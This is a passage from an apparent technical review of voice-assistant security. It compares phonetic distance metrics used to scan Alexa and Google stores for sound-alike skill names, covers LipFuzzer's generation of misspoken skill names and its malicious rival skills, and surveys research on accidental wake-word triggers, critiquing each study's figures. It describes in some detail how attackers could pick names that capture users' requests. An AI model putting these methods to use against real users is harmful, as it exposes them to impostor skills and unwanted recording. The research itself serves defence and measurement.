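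The scanner then finds the sequence of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one name into the other. The calculation works as it does for plain edit distance, but with the new weights in place of the fixed ones.

Take two invented names, "hut map" and "hit maps", and suppose that adding an S costs 0.98. The best alignment is:

| hut map | HH | AH | T | M | AE | P | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
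| **hit maps** | HH | IH | T | M | AE | P | S |
| **Cost** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The distance is 1.88, compared with a plain edit distance of 2.

The formula can't make any change very cheap. Each time a path replaces AH with IH, or the reverse, it uses up one appearance of each phoneme. If F counts appearances in both pronunciations of every pair, the fraction can therefore never exceed one half, and every change costs between 0.5 and 1. A cost near 0.5 would require two phonemes that hardly ever appear except in place of each other. (SkillFence, a later defence against squatting, reuses this metric.)

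### Where to set the threshold

To decide how close two names must be to count as a risk, Zhang and colleagues calculated the distances between the skill names in their experiment and what the assistants had recognised. The distance was 1.8 for synthesised speech and 3.4 for human speech. These figures are presumably averages, though Zhang and colleagues don't say so. Since no single change adds more than 1 to the distance, a distance of 3.4 requires at least four changes.

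The researchers set much stricter thresholds for the scan, 0 for identical pronunciations and 1 for similar ones. This reduces false alarms, but it also excludes many names like those that had worked in their tests, such as "Florida state quiz" and "read your app".

A threshold of 1 also makes the weights almost irrelevant. A single change never adds more than 1 to the distance, so it always passes. Two changes pass only if each adds exactly 0.5, the minimum. The scan should therefore find practically the same pairs as plain edit distance with a limit of one change. The weights would matter more at a higher threshold, or if a store used the distances to decide which pairs to review first.

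### What the scan found

Amazon's store had 19,670 third-party skills with 17,268 different invocation names. The table shows how many skills had at least one rival, meaning another skill whose name was within the threshold.

| Type of rival | Distance 0 | Distance 1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including identical spellings | 3,718 (19%) | 4,718 (24%) |
| Spelled differently | 531 (2.7%) | 2,630 (13%) |
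| Found through the added prefixes and suffixes | 345 (1.8%) | 938 (4.8%) |

The 2,630 skills are the best measure of how common sound-alikes were. Their share of the store is about four times the 3.3% that Kumar and colleagues' 381 pairs could involve, partly because the scanner accepts any single phoneme change, not just those Alexa had made in tests.

Duplicate names inflate these counts. "Cat fax" had 66 rivals, all called "cat facts", and each of those skills in turn had "cat fax" as a rival. This one pair of names therefore accounts for at least 67 of the 531 skills at distance 0. (The scanner must have accepted a pronunciation of "facts" without the T, since otherwise the distance would not be 0.)

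Google's store had only 1,001 skills, and at a threshold of 1 the scanner found four (0.4%) whose names sounded like another skill's. The figure for Amazon's store was 13%, but much of the gap comes from the stores' sizes. Amazon's store had about 17 times as many names, so each skill had about 17 times as many chances of a close match. If any two names in Google's store had been as likely to match closely as any two in Amazon's, about eight Google skills would have had a close match. Google's ban on duplicate names may explain some of the remaining difference, because a single sound-alike could not add dozens of identically named skills to the count.

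The scan did not test whether any of these skills received requests meant for another skill. A short distance is not enough for a hijack, as "boil" and "Boyle" showed.

A short distance between two names' pronunciations also doesn't show that a developer meant to deceive anyone. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence of intent came from the meaning of a name. Alongside the popular skill "dog fact" was one called "me a dog fact", which makes little sense by itself but would match the end of "tell me a dog fact". The researchers also found two skills called "SCUBA Diving Trivia" and "Soccer Geek" that both had the invocation name "space geek", as did 18 skills with facts about the universe. They considered this deliberate, but a developer who adapted a template and forgot to change its invocation name would have produced the same result. *SkillVet* later found that free templates were popular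 with developers of fact skills. More than 40% of the fact skills that gave one answer and then closed came from automated skill-building platforms.

### A second scan, of five English-language stores

*SkillVet* used skills collected in July 2020 and compared names within each of Amazon's five English-language stores. Its program changed digits to words, removed punctuation and looked up the pronunciations in the CMU dictionary, skipping names it could not find.

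For every remaining name, the program found the closest other name in the same store. It charged 1 for every phoneme change and divided the total by the length of the longer name:

normalised distance = number of phoneme changes / number of phonemes in the longer name

The table shows the share of names with another name within each threshold.

| Store | Names compared | 0.1 or less | 0.2 or less |
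|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,410 | 8.8% | 27.5% |
| United Kingdom | 21,950 | 7.8% | 24.2% |
| India | 21,389 | 14.3% | 31.3% |
| Canada | 19,209 | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| Australia | 17,974 | 6.9% (see below) | 24.7% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the Australian count at the stricter threshold as 673 names, which would be 3.7%. For the American store, the table lists 3,830 and 11,929 names within the two thresholds, but the text gives 3,215 and 7,332 skills.

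Most pairs at 0.1 or less were singular and plural versions of one name, such as "panda fact" and "panda facts". Alexa had confused "fact" with "facts", so a request for one skill in such a pair could open the other. Such pairs are also to be expected when many developers independently publish skills on the same subject.

Dividing by length makes the threshold much stricter for short names. One phoneme change gives a distance of 0.1 or less only if the longer name has at least ten phonemes. "Panda facts" has ten, so it qualifies, but "cat facts" has eight, so its distance from "cat fax" is 0.125. "Luck" and "lock" would have a distance of 0.33, above even the looser threshold, although Alexa regularly confused them. Two 20-phoneme names can differ by four changes and still have a distance of 0.2.

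*SkillVet* lists "sweet facts" and "wheat facts" as a pair with a phonetic distance below 0.1. In their usual pronunciations, they differ by one phoneme out of nine, or 0.11, so the program may have measured length differently from how the paper describes it.

The results can't show whether sound-alikes became more common after 2017, because Zhang and colleagues counted skills while *SkillVet* mostly counted names. A one-phoneme difference that passed the earlier scan might also fail the later one.

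### Do dictionary variants match recognition errors?

Zhang and colleagues based their edit costs on how pronunciations of the same word vary in a dictionary, and they don't report checking the costs against recognition errors. Sounds that alternate in a dictionary may not be the ones a recognizer confuses. Some speakers say "tomato" with EY and others with AA, though the two vowels are easy to tell apart. Conversely, B and P sound similar, but few English words can be pronounced with either.

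Recognisers' errors support treating the replacement of a vowel with a consonant as a bigger difference than its replacement with another vowel. *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models* (2026) examined which phonemes several versions of a recogniser substituted for others. They replaced misrecognised consonants with other consonants 81% to 82% of the time, and misrecognised vowels and vowel-like sounds with others from that group 87% to 90% of the time. If every phoneme were an equally likely replacement, the figures would be roughly half.

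The costs also need to distinguish between changes within each group. *SimPhon Speech Test* (2025) used a recogniser to simulate people listening to distorted speech. When simulating normal hearing in moderate noise, the recogniser confused T with D and B with P, and mistook S for F. A dictionary-based cost would be close to 1 for any of these pairs that rarely alternate in accepted pronunciations. With simulated hearing loss, the recogniser replaced some consonants with vowels, such as T with OW, so costs that suit one listening condition may not suit another.

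Variation between dialects gives some support to the assumption. *Inducing a measure of phonetic similarity* (2011) calculated distances between sounds from how pronunciations vary across dialects, then compared those distances with acoustic measurements. The two correlated fairly strongly in American English, Bulgarian, Tuscan and the Bantu languages of Gabon. This suggests that sounds which replace each other across dialects tend to be acoustically similar. But the study measured only the sounds, so it can't show that a recogniser will confuse them.

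### Other ways to measure similarity

Phonetic codes are simpler than phoneme distances. Soundex, one of the best known, keeps a word's first letter and replaces the later consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar-sounding letters such as D and T. "Sail" and "sale" get the same code, so a store could find them without comparing every pair of names, but "phish" and "fish" get different codes because their first letters differ. Metaphone, a later code, has rules for letter combinations such as "ph".

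*Evaluation of Phonetic Encoding Algorithms on Transcription Datasets* (Özbey, Kaplan and Kahya, 2026) scored 23 algorithms on whether they gave similar codes to English words with similar dictionary pronunciations, and different codes to words with different pronunciations. The Russell Index, the 1918 forerunner of Soundex, did best at matching similar words and worst at separating different ones. A store that used it would miss few similar names but have many false alarms to check. The study compared the codes with dictionary pronunciations, so it doesn't show which algorithm best predicts a recogniser's errors.

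Researchers can also score how alike two sounds are by how people produce them. One method in *Towards Accurate Phonetic Error Detection Through Phoneme Similarity Modeling* (2025) compares phonemes on eight features, including whether each is a vowel or a consonant, where in the mouth the speaker forms it, and whether the vocal cords vibrate. B and P differ only in the vibration of the vocal cords, so they score as very similar. This avoids the dictionary's problem with this pair, but the researchers still choose how much weight to give each feature.

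A company that runs a recogniser can instead learn the costs from its errors. Van Gysel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction*, describe how Apple researchers did this for film titles. In one of their examples, a user says "play Pandorum", the name of a film, and the recogniser writes "play Pandora", which opens a music app. Like Zhang and colleagues, they aligned phonemes with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, but they compared the recogniser's output with what people had actually said. They then calculated:

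P(o | o′) = number of times o′ became o / number of times o′ occurred

If D occurred 200 times and the recogniser turned it into T ten times, P(T | D) would be 0.05. P(D | T) is calculated separately, so this measure distinguishes errors that turn D into T from errors that turn T into D.

The researchers used these probabilities to search for other titles the user might have meant, then chose among the candidates using language and acoustic models. The word error rate fell from 4.79% to 4.58% for requests such as "play" followed by a title, and from 5.80% to 5.37% for titles alone. It stayed at 5.92% for general requests. Since several components worked together, the results don't show how much the phoneme probabilities contributed.

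### Learned sound embeddings

An embedding represents a word as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings*, Jeon (2024), another Apple researcher, trained a neural network to place recordings with the same pronunciation close together. A second network places a written sequence of phonemes near the centre of the matching recordings. The distance between two points measures how different the words sound.

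Jeon explains this distance with a thought experiment. Imagine recording every English speaker saying either "crater" or "creator". With enough recordings, some of "crater" would be identical to some of "creator". The similarity of the words is the number of identical pairs divided by the total number of recordings. It is 0 if the two sets never overlap and ½ if they match completely. Nobody could carry out this experiment, so Jeon approximates the result as:

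similarity = ½ × exp(−d² / 8σ²)

Here d is the distance between the two words' points, and σ is the spread of each word's recordings around its point. The formula assumes this spread is the same for every word and in every direction.

Jeon then tested the embeddings on recognition errors. The recogniser's 940,000-word vocabulary deliberately left out 10,000 test words, so it got every test recording wrong. It might write "invents" for "events", for example. A program then picked the test word that sounded closest to each wrong answer. The best embeddings recovered the right word 55.5% of the time, and edit distance with weighted substitutions recovered it 56.0% of the time. Counting every substitution as 1 instead of weighting it gave identical results.

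On this test, neither the learned embeddings nor the weights improved on plain edit distance. All three methods picked the wrong word more than 40% of the time. But the test used single words, and the weights came from Jeon's own embeddings of single phonemes, so weights based on a recogniser's errors might do better.

Comparing two embeddings is orders of magnitude faster than calculating an edit distance, according to Jeon. That speed matters when scanning a whole store, because the 17,268 names in Amazon's store in 2017 form about 149 million pairs.

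Like the phoneme error model, edit distance ignores neighbouring sounds. Droppo and Acero (2008), in *Context Dependent Phonetic String Edit Distance for Automatic Speech Recognition*, learned a phonetic distance from data and found that it performed well only when it took neighbouring sounds into account. Adding this distance to a recogniser's usual scores improved accuracy on spoken searches for businesses, which are closer to spoken skill names than Jeon's single words are.

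A recent test suggests that the written instructions given to a recogniser can matter more than a small difference in phoneme distance. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) used 679 pairs of similar-sounding words, 604 of them one phoneme change apart and 75 two changes apart. The test gave two speech-capable language models recordings of one word and written instructions containing the other. After extra training to use such instructions, the models never wrote the unspoken word when the instructions omitted it, but sometimes did when the instructions included it. They made this error more often when the instructions put the word in a full sentence. Pairs one change apart produced only slightly more errors than pairs two changes apart, but this comparison is uncertain because there were few of the more distant pairs.

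When the instructions contained both words, the models mostly wrote the one the speaker said. If an assistant gives its recogniser a list of registered names, the list could include both the target name and the squatting name, so a scan based on sound alone may overstate the risk for near-homophones.

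## LipFuzzer, which generates names from human slips of speech

Comparing pronunciations finds names that sound like the correct one, but users sometimes say the wrong name. Someone may remember "The True Bank Skill" as "The Truth Bank Skill". Even if the recogniser transcribes this perfectly, the result is a name that an attacker could have registered.

Yangyong Zhang, Xu and colleagues built LipFuzzer, a program to predict slips of speech, and described it in *Life after Speech Recognition* (2019). Nan Zhang led the earlier tests of sound-alike names. An attack based on slips of speech is closer to typosquatting than the attacks in the earlier studies, because it depends on an error by the user.

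### What counts as a slip

The researchers call these mistakes "lapsus", Latin for "slip", and cite an estimate that most people make between 7 and 22 verbal slips a day. These are some of their examples:

| Level | Intended | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | person, people | perple |
| Vocabulary | Show my yard camera | Turn on my yard camera |
| Grammar | He packed two trunks | He packs two trunked |

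LipFuzzer's definition of a slip also includes regional vocabulary, such as "hotdish", a Minnesotan word paired with "entree". The *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database*, a collection of errors in spoken English, excludes dialect and counts only unintended departures from what the speaker planned to say. The wider definition suits an attacker, who needs a wrong name that many people will say, because dialect words are used across a whole region and an accidental slip may never recur.

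### How the generator works

A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by feeding it many altered inputs. Random alterations would be little use here. "Open the truck" has 12 letters, each with 25 possible replacements, so there are 300 ways to change one letter and 41,250 ways to change two, but people would hardly ever say any of the results.

LipFuzzer instead uses what is known about how people misspeak. The researchers collected 498 pieces of linguistic knowledge from academic work and English-teaching websites: 53 about pronunciation, 264 about vocabulary and 181 about grammar. Of these, 223 came with examples, so a program could derive rules by comparing the intended and mistaken versions. The researchers wrote rules for the others by hand.

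Each rule has a condition and a change. *LipFuzzer*, the SUCCESS Lab research group's page for the released software, gives a rule that removes "the" or "a" when a command contains a singular proper noun. Other rules add "my" before a name, add an ending such as "-s", or replace "crypto" with "crypt".

The researchers then joined the rules into a graph. Each point represents a form a word can have, such as ending in "-ed", and arrows lead to the forms a speaker might use by mistake. The researchers call the graph a Bayesian network, but it mainly shows which changes are possible, with a probability on each arrow.

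To estimate the probabilities, the researchers recorded people recruited through Mechanical Turk as they repeated sentences, and counted how often each change occurred. Later recordings update the graph. When a speaker makes a particular change, its arrow gains a hit and every other arrow from the same point gains a miss. This amounts to:

weight = hits / (hits + misses)

As the paper describes it, the update rule doesn't count the times someone says the word correctly. A weight of 0.6 would then mean that a change accounts for 60% of the slips at that point, though slips there could still be rare.

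LipFuzzer starts from the original word and follows the arrows in the graph. It discards any change with a weight of 0.483 or less, along with any further changes that depend on it. This cutoff is strict enough that LipFuzzer would discard all four changes in the paper's example graph of word endings, which have weights of 0.08, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.41.

### Following one name through it

The researchers' main example is an invented banking skill. Users enable it by saying its store name, "The True Bank Skill", and open it by saying its invocation name, "True Bank".

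LipFuzzer starts with the command "Alexa, enable The True Bank Skill". It labels each word's grammatical role and looks up its phonemes, which for "true" are T R UW. Adding a final TH gives T R UW TH, or "truth". Study participants made the same slip with a real skill, "Thirty Two Money Tip with Nick True", when they said "Nick Truth". They also said "Nick Drew".

Suppose the recordings contained 20 slips on "true", 12 of them "truth" and eight "drew". The weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, so LipFuzzer would keep "truth" and discard "drew".

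A synthetic voice then says "Alexa, enable The Truth Bank Skill" to a real device. If Alexa does not enable the intended skill, the researchers call the variant "effective". An attacker could publish a skill under that name.

The enabling step was a weak point because Alexa required a nearly exact store name. Once a user had enabled a skill, Alexa accepted small mistakes such as "open True Banks". Google Assistant accepted them at every stage. But since 2017, Alexa users had been able to open skills without enabling them, so many would never say the store name.

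### How often the variants were "effective"

The researchers tested LipFuzzer on 1,104 commands from 460 popular Alexa skills. They also refined the graph by adding slips from their recordings.

| Version | Effective variants | Average variants per command |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 37.7% | 10.5 |
| After refinement | 42.5% | 15.92 |
| After refinement and cutoff | 59.52% | 9.57 |

According to the paper, the cutoff removed 49.9% of the variants, but the averages in the last column imply 40%. If the 49.9% figure is right, the cutoff kept about 70% of the effective variants (0.501 × 59.52 / 42.5), and about a quarter of the variants it removed would have been effective.

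These rates may be somewhat too high for other skills, because the researchers seem to have chosen the cutoff using the same commands on which they report its success. The recordings they used for refinement also came from the same pool of popular skills.

Researchers asked 60 people with some technical background to think of ways users might misspeak. The participants produced an average of 2.12 variants per command, far fewer than LipFuzzer. The comparison counts only the number of variants, so it doesn't show whose were more likely to occur in real speech.

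The paper formally defines a variant as effective if the assistant misinterprets it, for example by not enabling the intended skill. Elsewhere, it describes ineffective variants as ones that users are unlikely to say. The percentages are based on the formal definition, which even a nonsense string would meet because Alexa would find no skill by that name. An attacker needs a variant that people say, and only the weights in the graph take that into account.

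An "ineffective" variant can also be useful to an attacker. Nan Zhang and colleagues had noticed that an assistant could open the right skill from the wrong text until somebody registered that text as a name. LipFuzzer's test would count such a variant as harmless because no rival skill used that name yet.

### Scanning the two stores

The researchers next ran LipFuzzer on commands that developers had listed in Amazon's and Google's stores. It generated 497,059 variants for Alexa skills and 11,390 for Google's.

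| Store | Skills scanned | Skills flagged | Skills tested on a device | Skills confirmed "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32,892 | 26,790 (81%) | 1,000 | 715 (71.5%) |
| Google | 2,328 | 2,295 (99%) | 200 | 59 (29.5%) |

A flagged skill is one for which LipFuzzer could generate at least one variant. The researchers tested only a sample because each variant took 30 seconds to a minute to check. At that rate, the Alexa variants alone would have taken six months to a year of continuous testing.

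In the device test, a typical sign that a variant had failed was Alexa replying that it couldn't find the skill. The researchers consider their percentages lower bounds because they didn't count the times the assistant said nothing, which happened often, especially with Google Assistant. The percentages measure how many skills had a variant that failed. In most cases no rival skill existed to receive the request, so the 71.5% is not a hijack rate. It shows that Alexa often didn't recover from a plausible mistake, which someone could exploit by registering the mistaken name.

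Google's lower figure fits its more tolerant matching, but the uncounted silences could also explain part of the difference.

The paper compares its totals with the 531 potentially vulnerable Alexa skills in Nan Zhang and colleagues' study and the 25 in Kumar and colleagues'. This comparison makes LipFuzzer look far more productive than it was, because the 531 skills already shared the store with a skill whose name sounded identical. That is a much stricter condition than having one possible variant. LipFuzzer's 81% is more comparable to Kumar and colleagues' estimate that 72.5% of skill names could potentially be squatted, since both figures mostly count names for which a program could produce a candidate.

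The researchers looked more closely at several skills, including a game called "Skyrim Very Special Edition". Alexa did not enable it when the synthetic voice left out "Very", but did enable it when the voice said "Skyrim Very Specially Edition". LipFuzzer generated only two variants of PayPal's short name, so the researchers recommend simple, unique names. This advice partly conflicts with the evidence on recognition errors. Short words are easier to mishear, so a short name that reduces users' mistakes may lead to more recognition errors.

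### A small test with real rivals

To test an actual hijack, the researchers created the True Bank skill and uploaded four malicious rivals to Amazon's store, with names based on LipFuzzer's output. They showed 30 people example commands for the genuine skill, recorded them using it and played the recordings to Alexa. Three of the four rivals opened. (In their conference talk, Yangyong Zhang and colleagues say that all four did.)

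This is much better evidence of hijacking than the store scan, because people spoke the commands and rival skills received some of them. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 people reached a rival, so the result could have come from three of them or all 30. The recordings also went through Alexa's recogniser, so some rivals may have opened because Alexa misrecognised a name that the speaker had said correctly.

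A slip while enabling a skill could have lasting effects. At least two of the rivals had the same invocation name as the target, "True Bank". According to *Are you home alone?* (2020), a study of Alexa skills, when several skills shared an invocation name and a user had enabled only one, Alexa opened that one. If the same rule applied here, a user who once said "enable The Truth Bank Skill" would later get the impostor even when they correctly said "open True Bank".

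Mao, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to Chinese in *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages*. Their rules draw on speech errors, hesitations and phrases with similar meanings. They also built malicious skills and concluded that squatting on Chinese assistants was feasible.

### Recognition or text matching?

Kumar and colleagues had traced skill squatting to speech recognition, and in 2019 they called it "intrinsic to the speech-recognition service". Yangyong Zhang and colleagues attributed the problem mostly to the next stage, the intent classifier, which matches the transcribed text to a skill and a task.

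The evidence comes from 40 people who repeated commands for 30 popular skills from memory. The researchers discarded 209 of the 521 recordings that were incomplete or of poor quality, usually because of noise. They played the other 312 to an Echo, and 119 of them failed to produce the intended result. Two people then transcribed each failed recording, and they agreed on the wording of 109. When a synthetic voice read these 109 transcripts to the Echo, 84 (77%) failed again. The researchers attributed the other 25 failures to recogniser errors, mostly caused by the speakers' accents.

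Replaying the words in a synthetic voice removes the effects of accent, mumbling and background noise, but it does not guarantee correct recognition, as Nan Zhang and colleagues' tests had shown. The LipFuzzer researchers also checked Alexa's transcripts and found they matched the text given to the synthesiser. So in the 84 cases, Alexa apparently recognised the words correctly and still failed to carry out the request.

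Those words could themselves be wrong, however, if the user had misremembered the name. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Amazon's Alexa team, distinguishes requests that the user worded badly from those that the software misrecognized, such as "play maj and dragons" for "play imagine dragons", and those that it failed to understand. LipFuzzer's 77% combines badly worded requests with those that the software failed to understand.

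Yangyong Zhang and colleagues blame the classifier anyway because it is the last stage of interpretation and can correct mistakes from earlier stages, including the recogniser's. This is a good reason to improve the classifier, but it is little evidence of where the mistakes begin. More tolerant matching would also not settle the hardest case, in which a user says "The Truth Bank Skill" but means a different skill, and a skill with the spoken name exists.

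The choice of recordings favoured the researchers' explanation. Discarding noisy recordings removed many of the cases in which a recogniser was most likely to fail, and asking people to repeat unfamiliar names from memory made slips more likely. Kumar and colleagues' studio recordings had the opposite effect because they left speakers little room for mistakes, so both studies can be right about their own recordings.

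Results from other assistants also depend on which requests researchers examine. In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) studied 1,000 pairs of consecutive requests to a Japanese assistant, chosen because the user seemed to be rephrasing. Recognition caused 57.2% of the errors they found, and language understanding 31.2%. They cite other analyses in which recognition accounted for only 12% of errors in another assistant and 65.9% in a spoken dialogue system. They attribute the difference from the 12% figure to their focus on rephrasing, because users often try again when an assistant mishears them but tend to give up when it says it can't do what they asked.

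Recent failures are just as varied. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,030 different inputs that a German-language smartwatch assistant could not handle. About 71% were unintended, such as background speech. The rest included misheard words, such as "Tasten" (buttons) for "Tassen" (cups), and requests in which users changed their minds halfway through. None of these studies measured how often people open the wrong skill, so they can't settle the dispute over skill names. Hooda and colleagues define the underlying problem as a mismatch between what the user intends and what the assistant does, so they don't have to choose between the two stages.

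Amazon has also added a system, described by Ponnusamy and colleagues, that rewrites the transcript before Alexa interprets it. The system learns from millions of customers who rephrase a failed request and then succeed, so it can learn to correct common slips. In tests with real users, it reduced failures by more than 30% among the requests it rewrote. Some variants that LipFuzzer found effective may therefore now lead to the right result.

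But the system counts a session as successful if it finds no sign of failure, such as the user interrupting Alexa or giving up after an error. A squatting skill that convincingly imitates its target might cause neither of these, and the system would then have no evidence that the slip that led to the skill needed correcting.

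## Generating words that wake an assistant by mistake

Skill squatting begins after the user has woken the device. Before that, a smart speaker can mistake another word or sound for its wake word and start recording. Researchers call this an accidental trigger or a false wake-up. They have searched for phrases that cause it, much as others have searched for squatting names, and engineers now use such phrases to train better detectors.

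False wake-ups are mainly a privacy problem, because the smart speaker uploads whatever it hears next. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Google Assistant made recordings without hearing its wake words (Thubron, *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*). Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a similar case about Siri, and both companies denied wrongdoing. Google's settlement was still a proposal on 27 August 2026, the deadline for claims (Weaver, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*).

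### A yes-or-no decision on a small device

A wake-word detector only checks for one particular word, whereas a recogniser chooses among a huge number of possible word sequences, but the detector has to run all day on a cheap processor. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo. The model for the wake word "Computer" was smaller than 2 MB, and detection used about half of the processor's time.

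The detector gives the incoming sound a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57, the Echo turns on its light and starts sending audio to Amazon. It logs a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a near miss and uploads nothing. While the Echo is playing music or in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43, presumably because the user is harder to hear.

With a lower threshold, fewer users have to repeat themselves, but more sound-alikes wake the device. Engineers usually choose a tolerable rate of false wake-ups and then minimise missed wake-ups. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), for example, sets the threshold to allow at most 0.5 false wake-ups per hour.

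Amazon added a second check in 2017. A more powerful recogniser in the cloud checks the audio for the wake word and, if it doesn't find it, signals the Echo to stop uploading. The check takes one or two seconds, by which time the Echo has uploaded at least that much speech, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud recogniser makes the same mistake, the upload can last ten seconds or more.

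### Thirteen days of television, news and recorded speech

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of five American television series, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech, each sample twice. When a passage woke a device, they replayed it ten more times, and two people checked that nobody in it had said the wake word or a related word such as "Alexander".

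These are the results for the English wake words. The examples come from the paper and from the researchers' own website.

| Wake word | False wake-ups in 13 days of audio | A phrase that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana or Hey Cortana | 198 | Montana |
| Alexa | 100 | a lesson |
| Computer | 80 | commuter |
| Amazon | 67 | and the zone |
| Echo | 43 | tobacco |
| OK Google or Hey Google | 23 | OK, cool |
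| Hey Siri | 9 | a city |

"Alexa" had about one false wake-up for every three hours of audio. A household with the television on for only part of the day would have fewer per day than one that left it on continuously. The researchers did not vary the room, the distance or the volume. Six hours of noise without speech caused no false wake-ups, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* did wake "Alexa".

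For most wake words, the cloud check also accepted about half of the false wake-ups. "A letter" passed both checks for "Alexa", while "we like some privacy" passed only the one on the device. Microsoft's cloud check was much stricter and let through only eight of 197 false wake-ups for Cortana. The Cortana speaker therefore rarely answered by mistake, although its on-device detector was the worst.

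The false wake-ups were fairly stable, and about three quarters of those on Amazon's and Google's speakers recurred in at least four of the ten replays. They also depended on the language. Episodes of *Modern Family* falsely triggered the wake word "Computer" nine times in English and once in German. However, the German phrase "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") is easily confused with "Amazon".

The total number of triggers the project found is less clear. The 2020 paper describes a published collection of more than 1,000, but the journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), reports more than 350.

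### Searching a dictionary for more

Playing television for days is a slow way to find confusable phrases, so Schönherr and colleagues also tried to predict them. They had ten synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers and recorded 826 triggers. They then looked for a phoneme distance that would put these words near the top of a list:

distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted phonemes, N is the number of phonemes in the wake word, and s, d and i set how much each kind of change counts. The best values were 1.46 for substitutions, 1.30 for deletions and 0.24 for insertions, so an extra sound affects a detector much less than a missing one.

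This makes the distance depend on which word is the wake word. "Gecko" (G EH K OW) adds one sound to the wake word "Echo" (EH K OW), so its distance is 0.24 / 3 = 0.08. If "gecko" were the wake word, "echo" would be missing a sound, and its distance would be 1.30 / 4 = 0.325. Nan Zhang and colleagues' metric for skill names would give the same distance both ways.

The most advanced version of the researchers' formula also weights individual phonemes, using a recogniser instead of a dictionary. They took a synthetic recording of a word such as "little", removed or changed one phoneme in its transcript, and measured how much worse the recogniser then rated the match. They averaged the results over 100 words and ten voices to get a weight for each change. To test the formula, they tuned it on all the wake words but one, then counted how many known triggers for the remaining wake word were among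 the 100 words the formula placed nearest to it.

| Wake word | Triggers in the test | In the nearest 100, every change counting 1 | In the nearest 100, with all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 75 | 17 | 32 |
| Alexa | 52 | 9 | 24 |
| Cortana | 45 | 13 | 10 |
| Hey Cortana | 38 | 9 | 6 |
| Echo | 23 | 4 | 12 |
| Amazon | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| OK Google and Hey Google | 3 | 0 | 0 |
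| Total | 255 | 56 | 96 |

The weights helped considerably here, though they made no difference in Jeon's test on a recogniser's errors. But the test covers only 255 of the 826 triggers, because the researchers dropped any trigger that their formula could not place among the nearest 500 words even when they tuned it to that one word. Most of the words that woke the devices were therefore not sound-alikes of the kind the formula can describe.

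*LeakyPick* (2020) found something similar with an Echo Dot, which reacted reliably to 89 words. The researchers converted the words to Metaphone codes, and 52 of them were at least three edits away from "Alexa". They concluded that very different words can wake the device. But Metaphone ignores most vowels, so it can overstate how different a word sounds from "Alexa" when the two share vowels.

### Synthetic voices and real ones

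Schönherr and colleagues next applied their distance measure to phrases that people had said at recorded dinner parties. They synthesised the 300 nearest phrases for each wake word, 2,700 in all, and 132 woke an assistant. "Fresh parmesan" was mistaken for "Amazon", and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

Siegert (2021), in *Effects of Prosodic Variations on Accidental Triggers of a commercial Voice Assistant*, asked people to say the 89 phrases that had been mistaken for Amazon's wake words. He collected 5,251 usable recordings from 76 people and played each one twice to an Echo Dot. Only 150 recordings (2.9%) woke it, although 54 of the 76 people had at least one that did. Recordings with more variation in pitch were more likely to wake it.

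Part of this drop was predictable. A phrase made the list if it worked in at least one of ten synthetic voices, so it may have failed in the other nine. Most of Siegert's speakers were also not native English speakers, and they said the phrases in isolation. Nan Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite with skill names, which Alexa misheard far more often from people than from synthetic voices. The two results are compatible because Zhang's team counted any error on a name, while a false wake-up requires one particular error. Confusable phrases generated with speech synthesis, whether for attack or defence, still need testing with human speakers.

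### FakeWake

*FakeWake* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2021) generated candidate words with a genetic algorithm instead of searching a dictionary, which would have limited it to listed words. The program scores a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and produces the next batch by combining them and making random changes. It found 965 "fuzzy words", the paper's term for false wake words, across eight English and Chinese smart speakers. The total is a poor guide to how often a speaker wakes by mistake at home, because a program that builds on its earlier successes can produce many variations on one error.

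Plain edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one word into another, could not separate the words that woke a device from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts words by a series of simple tests, to find which sounds distinguished the two groups. If a detector relies heavily on one part of a word, it will tolerate large changes elsewhere, which would explain why edit distance works badly.

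*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) again tested words from a genetic algorithm on commercial assistants. The most effective ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. They sounded so much like the real wake words that a person might have made the same mistake. The survey describes "Alexa" as the most vulnerable because it is short. But "Echo" is shorter and had fewer than half as many false wake-ups in Schönherr and colleagues' recordings, so length can't be the whole explanation. The number of common words that sound like the wake word also matters.

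### Sound-alikes as training data

A detector learns from positive examples, which contain the wake word, and negative examples, which don't. Ordinary speech rarely contains anything close to the wake word, so it provides few of the hardest negative examples. Engineers can add these deliberately. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a device that wakes to "hey dotty" and whose training data included "hey dobby". Chen and colleagues retrained detectors with their fuzzy words as negative examples.

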